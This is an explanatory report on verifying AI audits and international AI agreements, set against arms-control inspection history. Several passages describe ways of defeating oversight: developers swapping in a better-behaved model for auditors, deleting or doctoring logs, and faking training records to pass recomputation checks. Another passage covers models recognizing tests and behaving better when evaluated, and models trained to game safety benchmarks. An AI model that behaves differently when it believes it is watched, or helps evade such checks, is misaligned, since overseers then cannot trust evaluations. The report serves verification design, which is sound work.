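| Evidence | Cleaning time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, files and logs | Minutes | Backups, other people's copies, a record of the deletion |
| A model behind an online interface | Seconds to minutes to swap it for another | Different answers from ordinary customer accounts |
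| A model's weights | Under an hour to copy elsewhere and delete | Other copies, network records |
| A training run in progress | Minutes to pause | Saved versions of the model, electricity records |
| A data centre | Impossible to hide quickly | The building, its power lines and its cooling equipment |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it to another site in about 27 minutes, whereas an Iraqi crew needed roughly an hour to burn one crate of paper.

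Digital evidence can also disappear without anyone deciding to destroy it. Many companies automatically delete logs after a fixed period to save space or protect their customers' privacy. If a system keeps logs for 30 days and an auditor gives six weeks' notice, every log from before the notice will be gone when the auditor arrives. The developer only has to leave the deletion setting on, and there is an innocent explanation for doing so.

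On the other hand, digital files tend to get copied. A training log may exist in a backup, in an engineer's own folder and on a cloud provider's server, and staff trying to remove it have to remember all these places. Iraq's Air Force failed to remove one incriminating document in seven years, partly because its significance was not obvious. A developer with thousands of employees and millions of internal messages could easily make the same mistake.

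Swapping a model is harder to detect because it may leave no gap. The developer controls which model answers each request, so it could send an auditor's questions to a better-behaved one. Officials who can buy samples under a cover identity might open ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those the auditor received. But this works only for products on sale. To check an internal model, they would have to examine the computers that run it.

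A data centre is the easiest thing for an outsider to find, since it is large and uses a lot of electricity. One that draws 100 megawatts uses 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days, which its supplier will normally have metered. Turning off the computers when inspectors arrive does not change that record. But the meter cannot show whether the computers were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A chemical production line presents a similar problem, because staff can switch it to a lawful product more easily than they can remove it.

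### Duties to keep records

Because a host could remove evidence from a site quickly, missile treaties forbade it to move anything once it knew which site would be inspected. The nearest equivalent for digital records is a duty to keep them. The AI Office can order a company to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance, and it can seal books and records during an inspection.

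A retention order also alerts the company that officials are interested, so it creates a gap like the hour before an INF freeze began. A missile crew could do little in that hour, but an employee can delete a folder in a few seconds. Nobody outside the company can see a file disappear, whereas a satellite might photograph a truck leaving during the freeze. The order does make the deletion an offence in itself, so if inspectors later find a backup, or a log that stops on the day the order arrived, they do not have to prove what was in the missing files.

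Officials can close most of the gap by arriving unannounced and handing over the retention order when they arrive. A permanent duty to keep records closes it completely, because it applies before the developer has any reason to delete them. SB 53 includes a narrow duty of this kind. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will also require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

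These duties cover only records that exist. A developer that expects an audit might stop writing things down, as Ritter did for his most sensitive inspections.

### When the model recognizes the test

Even if a developer does not know about a test in advance, its model may detect that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than it would with ordinary users, whether or not the developer intended this.

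Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, which means that, given a random test and a random example of real use, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

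The study shows that models could recognize many tests when researchers asked them to, but it does not show how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they change their behaviour as a result. It covers models from early 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

The earlier formula for leaks gives an idea of the possible effect. Suppose a model would misbehave in one out of every 100 tests if it did not recognize them. With 500 tests, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once is more than 99 per cent. If the model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Running 5,000 tests would bring it back above 99 per cent if recognition varies independently from one test to the next. But if every test shares some telltale feature, such as a fictional company name, the model may recognize all of them,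 in which case more tests would not help. The feature would then be like Iraq's hypothetical permanent source in the planning office.

Cotra notes that it is also hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the safety benchmarks. Giving the developer less notice would not solve either problem. Testers could instead make their tests resemble real use, or study records of what the model did when nobody was testing it, which is another reason for developers to keep logs.

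### Why developers want notice

Developers' strongest reason for wanting notice is security. An evaluator with access to a model's weights or training methods becomes a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but called the incidents near-misses.

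This justifies careful vetting, but the vetting can happen before the developer learns the audit date. States approve nuclear inspectors in advance, and an approved inspector can then arrive without notice. AI developers could approve a group of auditors and prepare secure computers for them before anyone chooses a date. Anthropic gave METR staff company hardware and office space, which showed that evaluators can work inside a developer's security system, although this also makes it easier for the developer to watch them.

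Trade secrets are a second concern. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors, and that details such as computing power and training methods are commercially sensitive. Advance notice is a poor way to protect such secrets from an auditor who needs to see them. The EU rules instead bind outside experts to confidentiality and require the Commission to consider any contracts those experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Redacting the final report also protects secrets without giving the developer time to alter the evidence, but the public then has to trust the auditor, as the METR assessment showed.

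Audits also take up engineers' time, and a company may need a few days to set up access to a complicated system. That is a fair reason to give notice before the first audit. If the access stays in place, later audits need much less preparation. But permanent access creates a security risk, because someone could steal an auditor's password. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping the accounts switched off until an auditor arrives in person. Staff would need only minutes to turn them on.

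## Proposals for surprise checks of AI training between states

METR could study Anthropic's records because the company invited it in. Rival states that agreed to limit AI could not count on that goodwill. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have been working out how states might verify one. In their main proposals, the developer hands over a record it can no longer change before learning which parts inspectors will check. The proposals depend more on this order than on inspectors arriving before the host can react.

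### What an agreement would need to verify

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a beneficial model and a criminal one can require the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Inspectors could therefore see every rack in a data centre and still not know whether the host was keeping the agreement. They would have to establish what the chips had computed, perhaps months earlier.

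*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state's declared uses of AI chips are accurately described and lawful, and that the state has declared every use. Undeclared work could be running in a known data centre or a secret one. A sensible cheater would exploit whichever part of the system inspectors check least well, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance at that weakest part.

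Some agreements need more reliable detection than others. New START could tolerate a few hidden warheads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It would ban member states from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though some less dangerous work could continue under international supervision. The commentary on the draft argues that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". A check that usually finds a violation a month after the event would suit a treaty like New START much better than one like this draft.

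### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's proposal is the starting point for much of the later work. While a large model is training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's built-in software would copy those weights at random moments, about once every ten days in his example. The chip would keep a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

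Inspectors would then choose chips at random from a register of all the developer's chips. They could visit the data centre, or have the chips sent to a neutral site if the host did not want foreigners in the building. They would check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights that led to the hashed weights.

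Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses about 3,800 of them for 30 days on a forbidden run. Each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one copy in that time. If inspectors examine 64 chips that month, the chance that at least one of them holds evidence is

1 − (1 − 0.038 × 0.95)^64 ≈ 90 per cent

If the developer knew beforehand which 64 chips inspectors would choose, it could keep the forbidden run off them. After the run, it would have to break into the chips to change the hashes, and Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. A week's notice therefore matters much less here than it did for inspections of files in a Baghdad ministry.

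Shavit identifies one way a developer could exploit notice, which is to leave the logging software off its chips until shortly before an inspection. He proposes making the chips report remotely, well in advance, that they have installed it.

The scheme aims to catch a training run within 30 days of its end, by which time the developer could have copied the finished model anywhere. Short notice would not solve this problem. Shavit suggests lowering the threshold and sampling continuously if the aim is to stop a run before it finishes. There is also no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would initially have to be exempt.

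### What later proposals say about access

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) borrows more directly from arms control. It lists ten methods, three of which are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Data centre inspections could be periodic, permanent like the American presence at Votkinsk, or modelled on the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A challenge inspection would come at "short notice", which the paper does not define in hours. It cites New START's 18 inspections a year as a precedent for a limited number of highly structured visits.

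Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Access therefore matters more in the early years of an agreement, when inspectors would have to rely on what they could see and whom they could question.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The proposal uses random selection throughout. Inspectors would recompute random parts of a training run, trace random chips from factory to scrapyard, and open a random sample of the sealed monitoring devices to check for tampering.

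*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers several possible agreements. Its assumptions about both the technology and the politics are deliberately pessimistic, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the paper.

The 2026 work is mostly about engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says checks of training transcripts still require research and development. It finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the security that cloud companies sell today and what would withstand a government with physical access to the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to enforce limits on computing power, including chip tracking and on-site inspections, but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which decided how much notice earlier treaties gave.

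### One check, step by step

The following check combines elements of several proposals.

1. Before training, the developer fixes its code, its settings and the order of its training data, and gives the inspectors a hash of them. Shavit would also require it to generate the model's starting weights from a short number by a known formula, so that it cannot pass off a half-trained model as a new one.
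2. The developer divides the training run into segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and end and notes which data it used.
3. The developer combines the hashes of all the segments into a single master hash and hands that over. This is the commitment. It reveals nothing about the model, but the developer can no longer alter any segment without the inspectors being able to tell.
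4. A random draw selects the segments to check.
5. The developer loads the selected segments into a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers with no outside connection that both sides have secured. The cluster confirms that the segments match the commitment.
6. The cluster repeats the training for each selected segment and compares the result with the weights the developer recorded. Only the verdict leaves the room.

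Three published systems choose what to check only after the records have been committed, although none is a treaty procedure. *SciCheck* (2026), which is meant for checking scientists' work, draws segments using a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *OVIG* (2026) selects stretches of a run only after the developer has finished training and posted its commitments. *Training Witnesses* (2026) records summaries of the model before and after each update, then computes a random number from those records to decide whether to check that update.

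If the draw is derived from the record and a developer can calculate the result before submitting, it could make tiny changes to a false record until it found a version that escaped the check. With a 5 per cent chance of a check, the first or second version would nearly always escape. The calculation must therefore include something the developer cannot predict. Rival states could each submit a sealed random number, open both and add them together. Neither side could then control or predict the draw as long as its rival's number was random.

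The comparison in the last step must allow some difference, because small hardware variations change the result of even an honest repetition. *SciCheck* measures how far the repeated result lands from the recorded one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. A strict limit on this distance causes false alarms. If an honest segment failed one time in 1,000, a check of 300 segments would wrongly flag an honest developer 26 per cent of the time. Inspectors would need to repeat a failed segment before treating it as a violation.

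### What a leaked draw does

Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 1 per cent of them, or 100. Inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that they miss every false one is

9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × … × 9,601/9,701 ≈ 5 per cent

Inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one false segment, using 3 per cent of the computation needed for the whole run. If only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would then have to check about 2,600 segments, or more than a quarter of the run.

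| What the developer knows before committing | 100 false segments | 10 false segments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the draw | 95% | 26% |
| Half of the selected segments | 79% | 14% |
| All of the selected segments | 0 | 0 |

A developer that knew in advance which 300 of the 10,000 segments the inspectors would check would have no reason to fake only 100. It could run those 300 honestly and invent the other 9,700, and the inspectors would still find that all 300 matched. This would free about 97 per cent of the computing power it claimed to be using, which it could divert to a forbidden model.

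The same knowledge is almost useless to the developer once it has committed. It can no longer correct a false segment, so it can only make the segment disappear, for example by reporting that a disk had failed. The rules would need to count a missing segment as a failed check, or at least allow very few missing segments.

Keeping every segment takes a lot of storage, about 20,000 terabytes for 10,000 saved copies of a model with a trillion weights. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by making a commitment and a draw after each pass through the training data, then deleting whatever the draw did not select. States could do the same every few days. But deleted segments can't be rechecked later with better tests, and Baker and colleagues think the prospect of such checks might deter cheating.

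### What recomputation can miss

The 95 per cent figure holds only if inspectors recognize every false segment they select. If they recognized only half, it would fall to 78 per cent. A random sample would be even less likely to catch some kinds of cheating.

A developer could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Every segment except the one at the join would be genuine, and a sample of 300 segments would have only a 3 per cent chance of including that one. Baker and colleagues also recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights.

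Dishonest code is harder to deal with, because a program could pretend to train a model while copying in finished weights hidden in the training data. If inspectors repeated the segment, they would get a perfect match, because they would be running the same code. They would have to check that the code has the structure of ordinary training. Shavit thinks inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, since the developer must commit to its transcript without knowing how they will examine it.

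Even an accurate record may cover only part of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the total computing work in all the declared runs with the total the chips could have done, which inspectors would estimate from power use and other measurements. But chips can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed. If a developer declares that its chips ran at 30 per cent when they reached 40, a quarter of their work is unaccounted for.

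### How the treaty devices carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares nuclear safeguards with possible AI equivalents one mechanism at a time. The devices in the table come from several treaties.

| Treaty device | AI counterpart | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Movement restrictions | Logs that the developer must preserve | Keep the evidence in place until inspectors see it |
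| Exit monitoring | Devices that record network traffic | Detect what leaves a site |
| Random selective access | Randomly chosen chips | Make the host prepare everything or take a risk |
| Mailbox declarations | Hash commitments | Fix the host's account before the check |

A permanent duty to preserve logs avoids the gap that movement restrictions leave before they take effect. But unlike a missile, which exists whether or not the host reports it, a log exists only because the host's own equipment wrote it, and preserving it achieves nothing if it was false from the start. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat a data centre inspection.

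A network monitor must handle far more traffic than a guard at a gate. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. The device also could not read encrypted data without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that both sides could trust to capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but a person could still carry a trained model out on a drive. The bigger difference from missile inspections is that a developer can train a forbidden model and use it without anything leaving the building, whereas moving a missile out of a base hides a violation that already exists.

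Chip sampling is the proposal closest to its historical counterpart, and the one where notice still matters. Suppose a state has registered 500,000 chips and secretly sent 5,000 of them to a hidden data centre. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them is missing. But if the state has a week to produce the chips, it can fetch the few missing ones that inspectors asked for. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when an operator borrows uranium from another plant. Sending chips to a neutral site would make the problem worse unless the state had to hand them over quickly.

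A hash commitment is like a mailbox declaration, but checking it is different. Training leaves no physical object that inspectors can weigh, as they would a uranium cylinder, so they have to repeat the computation using data that the developer supplies. The developer can also keep a second, secret set of records, because inspectors can use a hash to confirm that one set has not changed, but not that it is the only set.

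### Undeclared data centres

Commitments do not reveal undeclared data centres. A state could train a forbidden model at a secret site without making a commitment for it, and all its declared runs could still pass every check. As with the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, inspectors at declared sites could not find the violation.

Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for such sites with satellites and infrared cameras, and through electricity use, customs records, large payments and whistleblowers. A state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant. It could also spread the training across many small sites, which Baker and colleagues say would make inspections of suspected sites less useful.

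If inspectors tracked chips from the factory, they would not have to search a whole country for them. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips there and follow them to their owners. The main gap is chips sold before tracking begins, since nobody has a complete list of where they are.

If inspectors learned of a secret site, five days' warning would be enough for staff to wipe the data and remove the servers. Inspectors could still guess what the empty data centre had been for, as with the stripped buildings at Al Hamath in Iraq, but not which models the state had trained there.

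### Secrets, spies and costs

The obvious objection to these checks is that they could enable theft. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, which is far more than a missile inspector learns from the shape of a reentry vehicle. The trusted cluster is meant to prevent such theft, much as covers hid warheads from inspectors under New START. The host can watch the cables, search people as they leave, and limit the output to a few characters. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Not all current designs protect secrets this well. *OVIG*, for instance, offers no privacy for data during a dispute, which is when a rival state would most want to see it.

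Security features built into ordinary chips offer weaker protection. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They consider separate monitoring devices easier to secure, because those can be simple and both sides can take samples apart.

A monitoring device could also contain a hidden transmitter, and an inspector could be an intelligence officer. UNSCOM showed that the fear of spies among inspectors is reasonable. Baker and colleagues propose that the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. They accept that a list of data centres might help an enemy choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

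Escorts bring back the opposite problem, a host that spies on the inspectors. Random selection has an advantage here over UNSCOM's sealed envelopes. Iraq could hope to learn a target early because UNSCOM had chosen it days before. If a joint draw picks the segments after the commitment, the host has no earlier decision to discover through a microphone or a bribed official. The host could still learn about secret tests or a planned visit to a suspected site, since people have to choose those in advance. Inspectors would need to protect that information much as UNSCOM did.

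The cost depends mostly on the equipment. Shavit estimated that catching any training run of about 10^25 calculations among ten million chips worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more, about $120 billion for four million chips at $30,000 each, by Baker and colleagues' figures. Adding external sensors to existing chips would be cheaper, but could mean making and installing millions of devices.

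These proposals all require the host's continued consent. Shavit writes that refusing to cooperate would itself indicate guilt, as in a financial audit. But Iran and Iraq both accepted that suspicion for years rather than open certain sites, and each had reasons for refusing besides hiding weapons. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see inspections as a threat to their sovereignty. A state that believes it is winning a race to build powerful AI would have another reason to refuse.

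### Official interest

International bodies have begun to discuss verification in general terms. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls verification a foundation for trust and enforcement. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on ways for outsiders to confirm how a model was trained and whether its safety tests were done properly.

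On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a more political proposal. He called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

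The third aim comes closest to verification, but it concerns experts checking companies rather than states checking each other. The announcement does not mention on-site inspections or notice periods. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home.
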